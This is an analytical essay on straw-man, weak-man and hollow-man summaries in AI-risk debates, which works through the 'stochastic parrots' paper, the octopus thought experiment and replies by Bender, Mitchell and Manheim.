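# How AI safety writers summarize their critics: straw men, misreadings and replies

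## The camps in the dispute and what makes a summary a straw man

Computer scientists, philosophers, policy researchers and bloggers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, how likely that is, and what governments and companies should do about it. Those who warn of catastrophe have written many replies to their critics, and each reply has to begin by summarizing the critic's view. Readers who don't read the critic's own text know that view only from the summary.

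Critics often complain that AI safety writers summarize their views wrongly. They usually call such a summary a "straw man", meaning a false version of a view that is easier to refute than the real one. Only some of these complaints are right, and judging them requires knowing who the parties are and what counts as a straw man.

### The four camps

Safety writers are the researchers, bloggers and organisations who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold one of the starkest positions among them. Their concern is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. A Lawfare review quotes the thesis of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

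AI ethics critics put present harms first, such as bias, bad working conditions, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies, and they object to the focus on future superintelligence. They include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their best-known text, written with two colleagues, is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). It discusses the problems with ever larger language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text).

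Sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to general or superhuman intelligence, or that AI's effects will come fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects on the economy to take decades.

Optimists accept that AI may become very capable but think it will probably be controllable or benign. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue for this view in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

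Some writers change position or work with people from other camps. Narayanan and Kapoor used to write mainly about AI's present-day and near-term effects, under the name AI Snake Oil, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they renamed their newsletter when their focus shifted. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in Asterisk, with three people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Others reject the division into camps. Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, and he quotes Ben Recht, who considers "snake oil" and "normal technology" both ridiculous extremes. A summary of what "sceptics believe" is therefore likely to misrepresent some of them.

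Critics also misreport safety writers. Pope and Belrose wrote that "some people" point to jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) as an argument that AIs are difficult to control. A safety writer replied in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people worried about extinction do not make this argument. That claim is hard to establish about a whole community, and a single counterexample would refute it, but Pope and Belrose had not said who "some people" were.

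### The definition

The scope of a claim includes which systems, tasks and period it covers, and how strongly the author asserts it. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis covers only a superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding. A critic who reports the thesis as "AI will kill everyone" and then cites a harmless chatbot as a counterexample has refuted a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares did not make.

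Suppose one writer summarizes another's claim and raises an objection to it. The summary is a straw man if the objection succeeds against the summary but not against the original claim.

Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, describe the straw man by its form, misrepresentation, and its function, refuting an opponent. By this description, a writer who misstates a critic's view but doesn't argue against it has made an ordinary mistake, not a straw man.

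Suppose Vega, who studies courts, writes, "AI translation is unlikely to replace court interpreters within the next ten years." Her reasons are that courts change their procedures slowly, that judges will want somebody they can hold responsible because a mistranslation can send an innocent person to prison, and that witnesses find a human voice reassuring. Lund, a safety writer who expects much faster change, replies, "Vega thinks that machines will never translate as well as people. On most kinds of text they already do."

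Lund has changed the task from interpreting in court to translating in general, the period from ten years to forever, and the strength of the claim from "unlikely" to "never". His objection may well be true, but Vega could accept all of it and keep her forecast, because courts may go on employing interpreters long after the software is good.

Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, discuss a textbook case with the same structure. A citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertising on radio and television because it encourages teenagers to drink. A representative of the alcohol industry answers that you cannot get people to give up drinking, because they have been drinking for thousands of years. The citizen had not asked anybody to give up drinking. Walton and Macagno note, though, that teenagers are people, so if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody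 can get teenagers to stop either. This bears a little on the ban, so an objection to a misstated claim can still count somewhat against the actual one.

A writer can also distort an argument's premises or the step from premises to conclusion. Lund could have altered a premise by writing that, in Vega's view, courts never change their procedures. Or he could have altered the step by treating "courts change slowly" as a law without exceptions. One court that changed quickly would then seem to refute her, although she only said "unlikely". Walton and Macagno give examples of both kinds but leave open whether the second counts as a straw man. By the definition above it does, since the objection works only against the version without exceptions.

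### Weak men and hollow men

The textbook definitions of the straw man that Walton and Macagno collect all involve misrepresentation or distortion. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin identified another form that involves no misquotation. As Ribeiro explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), a writer using the representation form misrepresents the strength of one opponent's argument, while a writer using the selection form misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general by answering a relatively weak opponent. In a 2011 paper, Scott Aikin and John Casey named the selection form the "weak man" and added a third form, the "hollow man".

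A weak man is a real but poor version of the opposing view, which a writer refutes as if it were the best one. Lund can make one out of Vega's own words by quoting her third reason exactly, citing a survey in which witnesses did not care who interpreted for them, and concluding that the case for human interpreters has failed. He can also find a columnist who wrote that machines cannot interpret because they have no souls. If he answers the columnist and announces that the doubters have no good arguments, he has made a weak man of the whole camp's view.

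Lund's quotations are accurate, so checking them will not reveal the fault. He falsely implies, though he may never write it down, that the argument he chose is as good as the rest. Without that implication, there would be no fault. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) imagines two people laughing at a blogger's claim that gay marriage would leave nothing to stop him from marrying his box turtle. Neither suggests that this is the best argument on that side, and refuting a bad argument can be useful when it has many followers. In Aikin and Casey's view, all these moves are fallacious because the writer uses them to close the discussion early and to present the opponents as not worth hearing.

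How common the bad argument is also matters. Bryan Caplan argues in *The Straw Man Straw Man* that a critic who attacks a foolish argument is unfair only if he overstates how common it is. If most adherents do hold it, the fault is theirs. Anyone who alleges a straw man should therefore compare how common the critic says the argument is with how common surveys find it to be. This rule works well for claims about what "most sceptics" or "most optimists" think, but it does not help Lund if he claims to have answered Vega, because the number of columnists who believe in souls has no bearing on what she wrote.

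A hollow man is a view that a writer attributes to opponents although no identifiable person holds it. "Some people will tell you that a computer cannot even conjugate a verb," Lund writes, and then he prints a page of correctly conjugated verbs. Aikin and Casey regard "some say" and "some might say" as the usual signs, because they hide who holds the view and protect the writer from a charge of lying. These phrases don't prove that nobody holds the view. Somebody may think that computers cannot conjugate verbs, and if Lund names that person, his hollow man becomes a weak man at worst.

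### Five things that resemble a straw man

Every summary leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. If Lund writes that "Vega doubts that AI will replace court interpreters any time soon", he drops the ten years and all three reasons. But any evidence against his sentence, such as news that the courts will dismiss their interpreters next spring, would count equally against hers. A summary doesn't have to keep the author's words either. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, compares four rewordings of one argument, that the state should support young parents better because a child brings "a lot of financial charges". Saying that a child "can be a financial weight", or that parents "are under economic pressure", is more or less acceptable. Saying that a child "means financial ruin" exaggerates, and saying that "it only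 is about the money" adds a thought that the speaker did not express.

Published summaries often mix errors that don't affect the argument with errors that do. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Their opening paragraph mentions only electricity and the internet, but no objection depends on the car. He also writes that, on their view, AI will not be the end of anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot be certain of their predictions and are describing what they see as the median outcome. Somebody who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe would therefore disagree with Thompson's version of their view, but need not disagree with them. The second error does no harm in a friendly article, but an opponent could build a refutation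 on it.

A writer may also infer a critic's view and openly mark it as an inference. Lund writes: "Vega says that courts change slowly. We take this to imply that she expects hospitals to change slowly as well." The reader can tell which claim is Vega's and which is Lund's inference. Walton and Macagno call this reasoning an "argument from commitment". The evidence commits a person to one proposition, and people who accept that proposition generally accept a second, so this person is taken to accept the second too. They ask two questions of such an argument. Does the evidence really commit the person to the first proposition, and is there an exception to the link in this case? Vega may answer that courts are slow because of the law of evidence, which hospitals do not have to follow. Lund's inference then fails, but he has not misreported her. If he writes three paragraphs later that "Vega's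 claim about hospitals is false", however, he presents his inference as her claim and sets up a straw man.

In a *reductio ad absurdum*, a writer takes a premise that the opponent actually holds, derives from it something that everybody rejects, and concludes that the premise is false. "If courts change as slowly as Vega believes," Lund writes, "they would have kept their stenographers for decades after digital recorders arrived. They replaced them in four years." Lund is relying on Vega to agree that the stenographers are gone. A reader may still mistake the absurd consequence for a report of her view and wrongly call the argument a straw man. The charge would be fair if Lund had written "If courts never changed, we would still have trial by combat," because Vega did not say that courts never change.

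Talking past an author means objecting to a claim after interpreting its key words by one's own assumptions instead of the author's. Vega uses "replace" to mean that courts stop employing interpreters, while Lund takes it to mean that software can do the task as well as a person. He quotes her whole sentence word for word and answers, "Of course AI will replace them within ten years. The software is nearly good enough now." Lewiński gives the example of a job interview. A candidate says he has written "a number of books" on his topic, but a committee member can find only one with him as its single or first author. The candidate was counting co-authored books, a book in press and a manuscript. Since nobody has settled what counts as having written a book, Lewiński thinks neither of them is necessarily misrepresenting a "real position". He also thinks some alleged straw men are reasonable arguments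 about the meaning of words.

Disagreements about AI are prone to straw men because the camps start so far apart. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the biggest disagreement between the two sides "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor write in a section heading of their guide that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. But this distance does not excuse a critic who keeps using a word in another sense after the author has clearly defined it, because the critic knows, or ought to know, that the author did not make the claim being attacked.

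Sometimes the author is at fault for wording the claim badly. Suppose Vega had written only that "AI will not replace interpreters". Lund reports her as saying that AI will never replace interpreters, in court or anywhere else, and objects that hotels have already stopped hiring them. This is a fair summary of what she published. If she then explains that she meant only courts over the next ten years, she has improved her claim, and Lund should answer the new version but need not apologize for the summary.

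Ambiguous wording is harder to judge. In 1999 Al Gore said in a television interview that during his time in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and people soon repeated that he claimed to have invented it. Walton and Macagno give arguments on both sides. Saying that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb doesn't suggest that he built it, but saying that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening a court of arbitration does suggest that he opened it. They side with Gore because he was talking about his record as a legislator, and they say that anyone who reports an ambiguous sentence must give reasons for the reading they pick.

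A catchy title can cause similar trouble. A reviewer for Jotwell, who admires the label "AI as Normal Technology", predicts that it "will lead to constructive misinterpretation". But Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their first paragraph that "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity, so only someone who read no further than the title has an excuse for misreading it.

### Intent, and summaries that improve the original

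Some definitions require a straw man to be deliberate. In one textbook that Walton and Macagno quote, the arguer distorts the opponent's argument "for the purpose of more easily attacking it", and the Oxford English Dictionary, as Lewiński cites it, refers to an "intentionally misrepresented proposition". Two other textbooks on Walton and Macagno's list do not mention purpose. Lewiński does not think intent is necessary, and there are good reasons to agree with him. Lund may have read Vega in a hurry, or copied his account of her from a colleague's blog, but his readers will believe the same false thing about her as if he had lied. Anyone can check Lund's reply against Vega's article, but nobody can look up what he was thinking. The accusation that he did it on purpose is a separate claim about motive and needs its own evidence.

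Readers are also unlikely to notice the error. In *Fooling the Victim* (2021), Stevens agrees with Aikin and Casey that a straw man typically distorts one person's view and deceives someone else. Vega would spot the change at once, but Lund's readers have no reason to suspect it, and neither does Lund if he was merely careless.

A summary can also misreport an argument by improving it. Bloggers often praise this practice as "steelmanning". Aikin and Casey call it the iron man, and *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016) separates its proper uses from its improper ones. Their conference paper discusses a 2012 television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's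 presidency than at the beginning. That claim was far more defensible than Cantor's, but it was not the one under discussion. Aikin and Casey argue that iron-manning Cantor in this way straw-manned Stahl, who looked ignorant even though she had been right.

Out of pure courtesy, Lund could write that Vega defends every defendant's right to a human interpreter. That position is interesting and easier to defend than her forecast, but she never took it. Ortiz, who used figures from court budgets to attack the forecast, would then seem to have misunderstood her. This error is the reverse of a straw man, because an objection that succeeds against C, her actual claim, fails against C′, Lund's version of it.

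Writers can still use strong versions of other people's views. Aikin and Casey grant that debating the strongest opponent is the best way to reach the truth, and that a writer may have to construct that opponent. Lund only has to say that the stronger argument is his own, for example by writing, "A better argument than Vega's would be the following."

### The side-by-side test

Aikin and Casey (2017) write in *Straw man* that the fallacy depends on people not knowing that an opponent has been misrepresented, and that they can detect it only by knowing the correct representation. In practice this means reading the summary next to the original. The historian A. J. P. Taylor did this in 1961, after Hugh Trevor-Roper harshly criticized his book on the origins of the Second World War. Taylor printed an eleven-row table with Trevor-Roper's statements about the book on the left and quotations from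 it on the right. In one row, Trevor-Roper claimed that Taylor thought western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest" demands. In the passage opposite, Taylor wrote that British statesmen had tried to balance firmness and conciliation and had struck the wrong balance. He neither called the demands modest nor said that anybody should have granted them.

Walton and Macagno, who retell the quarrel, develop a nine-step procedure for such cases. Its essentials fit into four steps:

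1. Quote the source: the passage in which the author makes the claim, with enough of the surrounding text to show its scope.
2. Quote the summary, together with the objection that follows it.
3. Name the change, for example a longer period, a missing "unlikely" or a different task. If nobody can name one, the charge of distortion fails.
4. Ask whether the objection still works against the original.

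In the first step, the burden of proof falls on the person who attributed the view. If Lund cannot produce a passage in which Vega says what Lund reports, his attack fails before the fourth step.

Trevor-Roper pointed out a weakness in Taylor's method in his reply. He wrote that he had summarised a whole book, so his summary drew on many passages and did not correspond to any single one. He added that Taylor was so inconsistent that it was hard to tell what he meant. Walton and Macagno think Trevor-Roper's point is basically valid and that a table of matched quotations looks more decisive than it is, but they find his defence weak overall and note that he did not discuss the table's row on Hitler's demands. So when a safety writer condenses a long essay or a career, one passage that does not match is not enough to show that the summary is a straw man. A fair test compares the summary with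 the passage that best supports it, from anywhere in the author's work.

Omissions need separate attention because a reader can find them only by reading the whole original. In 2015 the Indian campaign group SaveTheInternet.in used a table like Taylor's to criticise a discussion paper by the country's telecoms regulator, in which a box purported to quote The Economist. The campaigners used one colour for sentences they said the regulator had inserted and another for sentences it had removed without saying so.

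The test works better for distortion than for the other two forms. For a weak man, the third step requires naming a stronger argument that the writer passed over, and for a hollow man, the first step is a search for anyone who holds the view.

An author's later statements count as evidence. Vega knows her other articles, and she can point to the paragraph that explains what "replace" means. But her protest does not settle the matter. In Lewiński's interview, the candidate tells the committee not to twist his words, although it has understood "written a number of books" as most committees would. Authors also sometimes back away from what they said. Suppose Vega protests, "I never said never." She wrote "ten years" in her article, so on the article alone she is right. But if she told a newspaper the year before that no machine will ever take an interpreter's place in court, Lund did not invent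 his version, and she can complain only that he answered a careless remark and ignored the considered one. Any verdict can change when a new passage or a better reading turns up, and Walton and Macagno's procedure allows for this. An author's silence proves little, because many authors never see the summary.

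## "Stochastic parrots": a description read as a prediction about ability

The side-by-side test begins with the critic's own text, which for "stochastic parrot" is a fourteen-page conference paper about the drawbacks of building ever larger language models. The paper defines the phrase in one sentence on its eighth page, and most of it is about other subjects.

### The risks of larger models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, were worried about models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google's Switch-C, which has about nine times as many. They begin with the environment, citing an estimate that training a single model, with an automatic search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They point out that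 the sea will probably cover the Maldives by 2100, and that nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The expense of training also keeps researchers with small budgets out of the field.

"Stochastic Parrots" then discusses training data. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so lost some of what gay people had written for each other. Models pick up stereotypes and abuse from such data, and nobody can trace the harm to its source if the data is undocumented.

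Other risks arise because people take a machine's text for a person's words. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system mistranslated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them". Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers. Models can also leak personal information from their training data, and larger models leak more. Researchers who compete for top benchmark scores have less time for methods that need less data.

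None of these warnings depends on the models performing badly. Bender and colleagues call the models' gains on tests of language understanding "striking" and write that the models had "bulldozed" existing tests. Some of the dangers grow as the models improve. For example, readers are more likely to believe a fluent mistranslation than a clumsy one.

### The sentence about the parrot

The phrase comes at the end of a passage about readers. Bender and colleagues write that people understand each other by guessing what the other person believes, intends and already knows. People do this out of habit, even when the writer is a stranger, so they also do it with machine text, even though no writer intended anything by it.

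Bender and colleagues also write that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent (what a speaker wants to get across), in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. A few lines later, in a sentence that opens by warning that the output can give a different impression, they define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. The system combines these forms according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). Bender and colleagues find it dangerous that such text can enter a conversation without anybody being accountable for its truth.

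The passage therefore contains one claim about readers, who find meaning in the text whether or not it has any, and another about models, which produce text without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues support the second claim mainly with an argument Bender had published a year earlier.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, it began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The argument has four premises:

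1. Meaning relates language to something outside language. Bender and Koller write E for the set of expressions and I for the set of communicative intents, and they define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. M is a set of pairs (e, i), in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i.
2. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Somebody who understands "Open the window!" arrives at a wish about a real window.
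3. Developers train a language model only to predict strings of text, so it encounters E and never I.
4. Text alone does not carry enough information to work out which intents go with which expressions.

They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They conclude the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses. Premise 3 is true by their definition of a language model, so the argument depends mainly on premise 4, which they support with a story.

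A and B, who both speak English, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

O has no trouble with small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller write that O would fail at this point, though the bear might eat A before she noticed.

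O is hyper-intelligent and may listen for as long as he likes, so the argument does not depend on the learner being stupid or short of text. Bender and Koller make the same point with a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but never seen what any program does, and must now run one. They call this test "ridiculous" and say its unfairness is the point, since the training data lacked what the model would need to pass.

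Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They gave GPT-2 the problem of the bear and the sticks, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They expect failure because people constantly think of new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a learner that finds general patterns does not have to memorize every pair, and O himself generalizes across words that occur in similar contexts. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and anyone who points this out is answering a prediction that Bender and Koller made.

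It is harder to say whether it refutes them, because the argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from dialogues marked as successful or not, or from Java code with unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Companies now train many chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Such a chatbot falls at least partly outside the argument, so its good advice does not disprove premise 4, and the octopus example cannot show that the chatbot understands nothing.

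Bender and Koller also named a result that would seem to contradict them. Translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without matched translations, might one day become as accurate as systems that have them. Bender and Koller add that this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic who cites such a success can therefore expect the reply that the task was easier than it looked.

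### How the phrase became a hypothesis

People often use "stochastic parrot" as the name of a theory that LLMs only repeat text and cannot reason, so each new model that solves a harder problem seems to refute it. A July 2025 version of Wikipedia's *Stochastic parrot* called the phrase a "disparaging metaphor" for systems that mimic text without real understanding. It added that benchmark studies and Geoffrey Hinton had challenged the metaphor by documenting reasoning and problem-solving in newer models. Hinton, a computer scientist who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, is a safety writer, but the wording is that of Wikipedia's editors and is not grounds for accusing him of a straw man.

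In 2023, a post titled *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety writers publish. The title implies that the hypothesis was tenable for older models and became doubtful with newer ones. But the 2021 paper's claim about meaning doesn't depend on a model's generation, because it covers any system trained only to predict text. The title alone doesn't show that the writer misread the paper, since someone may use the name for the popular theory without attributing it to Bender.

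Friendly journalists restate the claim in much the same way. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) says the metaphor stresses that the models repeat their training data probabilistically. It also credits the phrase and the findings about bias and environmental impact to different studies, although both come from the 2021 paper. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) says chatbots repeat whatever is most probable in a conversation. But Bender and Koller thought the octopus could "produce new sentences" of the kind B used to write, and "stitching together" also suggests new combinations of old material.

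Several headlines in *Media*, Bender's list of her press appearances, nevertheless present versions of the popular theory as quotations from her. In 2023 a La Repubblica headline quoted her as calling ChatGPT "soltanto un pappagallo" (only a parrot). Le Monde's English headline in 2024 was "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". In 2025 a headline from the Swiss broadcaster RTS described AI as a stochastic parrot "sans faculté de raisonnement" (without the ability to reason). Editors write headlines and often sharpen what an interviewee said, so these are poor evidence of her exact words. But they do show that a writer could have taken the idea of a parrot that repeats without reasoning from coverage of Bender, rather than inventing it.

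Two writers who went back to the paper were more careful. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, thinks the paper should have been split into at least two, one raising its many valid concerns about ethics and another making the claim about parrots, which Gyges calls "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail".

The safety writer David Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, calls the parrot critique "philosophically undead" because it is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. He credits Bender and her colleagues with identifying several dangers and with a reasonable case that "then-current LLMs lacked genuine understanding". "Then-current" narrows their claim, because although their evidence came from the models of the time, the theoretical argument they took from the octopus paper was not limited to those models. He also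 starts his quotation of their famous sentence at "an LM is", which drops the opening clause about how the output seems to an observer. Bender (2024) left out the same clause when she quoted herself in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, her slides for a lecture at Harvey Mudd College.

### What Bender and Mitchell replied

In March 2023, the paper's four authors objected to its use in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In 2026, two of them returned to the phrase itself. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) offers his own close reading of the passage in *🎯🦜* and calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

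Bender's post *Stochastic Parrots* (May 2026), subtitled "Frequently Unasked Questions", mostly answers people on social media, where she has watched the phrase spread for five years. She names few of them, so her complaints are not evidence about safety writers in general. The journalist Jesse Singal reports in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* that Manheim wrote his post because he was tired of people who repeat "stochastic parrot" without specifying the argument. Manheim also didn't say on X who these people were.

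Bender denies that the phrase is an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Her objection applies to any safety writers who announce that a new model has falsified "the stochastic parrot hypothesis". She is right about the phrase itself, which is a label. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces it by claiming that language models produce text without any reference to meaning, after denying that the text rests on a model of the world. Evidence can count against these claims even if they are descriptions, because a description can be wrong.

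Bender also rejects the word "just", as in "LLMs are just stochastic parrots", because it implies a scale that she does not use. Presumably the scale would run from parrots up to people, and models would climb it as they improved. The 2021 paper contains no such ranking, so a writer who says the latest model has risen above parrots is not rebutting a claim the paper made. She also connects the word with dehumanization, and on a lecture slide, Bender (2025) put the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" directly before her definitions of that term. Bender and Koller did use the image of a hill with human-like understanding at the top, but they used it to ask whether researchers were on the right hill at all.

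Her remaining point is that she is criticizing how people treat the output. The 2021 passage supports this, since its heading is "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". The octopus story does too, because A does all the work of making sense of O's replies. Bender told El Español that people imagine a mind behind the text, and that this mind does not exist.

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", takes the same view. People associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". In a comment on his own post, Manheim agrees that people humanize AI too readily and that the paper warns about it, but he finds the warning in the paragraph after the famous sentence and thinks the phrase was not meant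 to make this argument. The text supports Mitchell's reading. The famous sentence opens by contrasting how the output seems with what the system is, in a clause that Manheim omits from his quotation. The lines before that sentence explain why people see meaning where there may be none.

Bender repeated some of her points in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, which her press list dates to June 30, 2026. According to AInauten's summary, she said that the phrase only ever referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, not to all AI, and that she did not mean it as an insult. In her 2024 slides, she had already complained that people talk about ChatGPT, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the image generator DALL-E as if they were the same thing. So a writer who cites AlphaFold's successes to refute the parrot paper is talking about a different kind of system, and the objection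 fails.

By Bender's account, the phrase "stochastic parrots", which some safety writers may hear as contempt for AI research, came partly from one of the best-known safety writers. She says one source was a 2020 email in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote of "randomized parrots".

The restriction to language models becomes awkward when companies build larger systems around them. According to Manheim, Mitchell distinguishes these "AI systems" from the language models inside them and does not count them as stochastic parrots. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio writes that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which several model instances plan and carry out tasks together. He calls these "stochastic flocks". If defenders limit the phrase in this way, they cannot use it to refute a safety writer's worries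 about what AI agents will do, and an agent's success at a long task does not refute it.

### Models of the world

Of the claims in the passage, experiments can most directly test the one that machine text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Bender and colleagues add that it "can't have been", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that a model has communicative intent or a picture of its reader, but it has no bearing on whether the model represents cities, dates or the rules of a game. To argue that it doesn't, they have to rely on the octopus thought experiment.

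Researchers have looked inside models for such representations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. From the model's internal activity, they could work out which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This suggests that the model used the representation to choose its moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined Llama 2, a Meta model trained on ordinary text. They could estimate places' latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity on their names.

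These findings count against "any model of the world" if the phrase has its ordinary meaning. A system that keeps track of an Othello board and moves accordingly has a model of something besides text, though a small one. But Othello is much simpler than the world people talk about, and a map of place names inside Llama 2 does not prove that the model uses it to answer a given question about travel.

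Bender and Koller addressed this type of evidence in 2020. They granted that a network's internal representations "capture certain aspects of meaning", such as which words are similar, but called these only a weak reflection of meaning because they lacked interpretations. On this view, the researchers supply the interpretation when they label one pattern "latitude", just as A supplied it for O. The reply has some force for "meaning", which they define as requiring communicative intent. It is much weaker for "model of the world", since a weather model is a model of the weather whether or not it has intentions. A safety writer who cites the Othello result against that phrase has understood the phrase correctly, but one who cites it as proof that chatbots mean what they write is not answering Bender, because her definition of meaning requires communicative intent.

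Bender has not softened the claim about models. She told El País in 2026 that language models only manipulate form, and her description in her 2024 slides was narrower still, with next letters and punctuation being "the only thing an LLM 'learns'". She mentions human ratings in the slides but assigns them to "system design", separate from the model. That separation is hard to maintain, because companies use the ratings to adjust the model's parameters. The ratings give the model information about which replies satisfied somebody, and Bender and Koller had accepted in 2020 that dialogues with notes on whether they succeeded carry a signal about the proper use of words.

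### "Just by chance"

The slides contain a stronger claim about performance. Under the heading "Chatbots are not a good replacement for search", Bender wrote, "When the output is correct, this is just by chance". The Student Life, a college newspaper, reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* that she said much the same aloud on November 12, 2024, adding, "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball, right?" The toy gives one of twenty stock replies, whatever the question.

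The remark can be taken in two ways. She may have meant that the answers are no more reliable than the toy's, which is false. Luck cannot explain a system that gives the right date for nine out of ten historical events, because there are thousands of wrong dates to choose from. Or she may have meant that nothing in the system aims at the truth, so the same process produces both true and false sentences. On the same slide, she calls a hypothetical search chatbot that is correct 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is correct half the time, presumably because people would stop checking it. This supports the second interpretation, since she could hardly consider such a chatbot if she thought that chatbots must perform like the toy.

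The audience at Harvey Mudd heard about the Magic 8 ball, however, so a safety writer who answers the remark with accuracy figures is responding to what she said in public. It would be fair to mention the other interpretation too, but not to attribute the Magic 8 ball to the 2021 paper. Bender and colleagues wrote there that models combine forms "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", which is very different from answering at random.

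### Which objections reach the original

The dispute is usually about performance, which Bender now treats as irrelevant. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They also list "reasoning" among the words that mislead people about machines. Someone who says Bender denies that LLMs can reason is therefore close to her present view. But pointing to a model that solves hard puzzles does not answer her, because she objects to the word itself and would still object if the model solved them all.

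In 2021 Bender and her colleagues did use performance as evidence. They wrote that careful changes to the test data can show that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on a test. Bender and Koller describe a case in which BERT, an early language model from Google, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments but fell to the level of guessing when researchers added altered examples that negated part of the originals. If failing an altered test is evidence against understanding, passing one must be at least some evidence for it. A safety writer who cites a newer model's success on altered tests is therefore using the same kind of evidence as Bender and her colleagues, who need a better reply than that performance is irrelevant.

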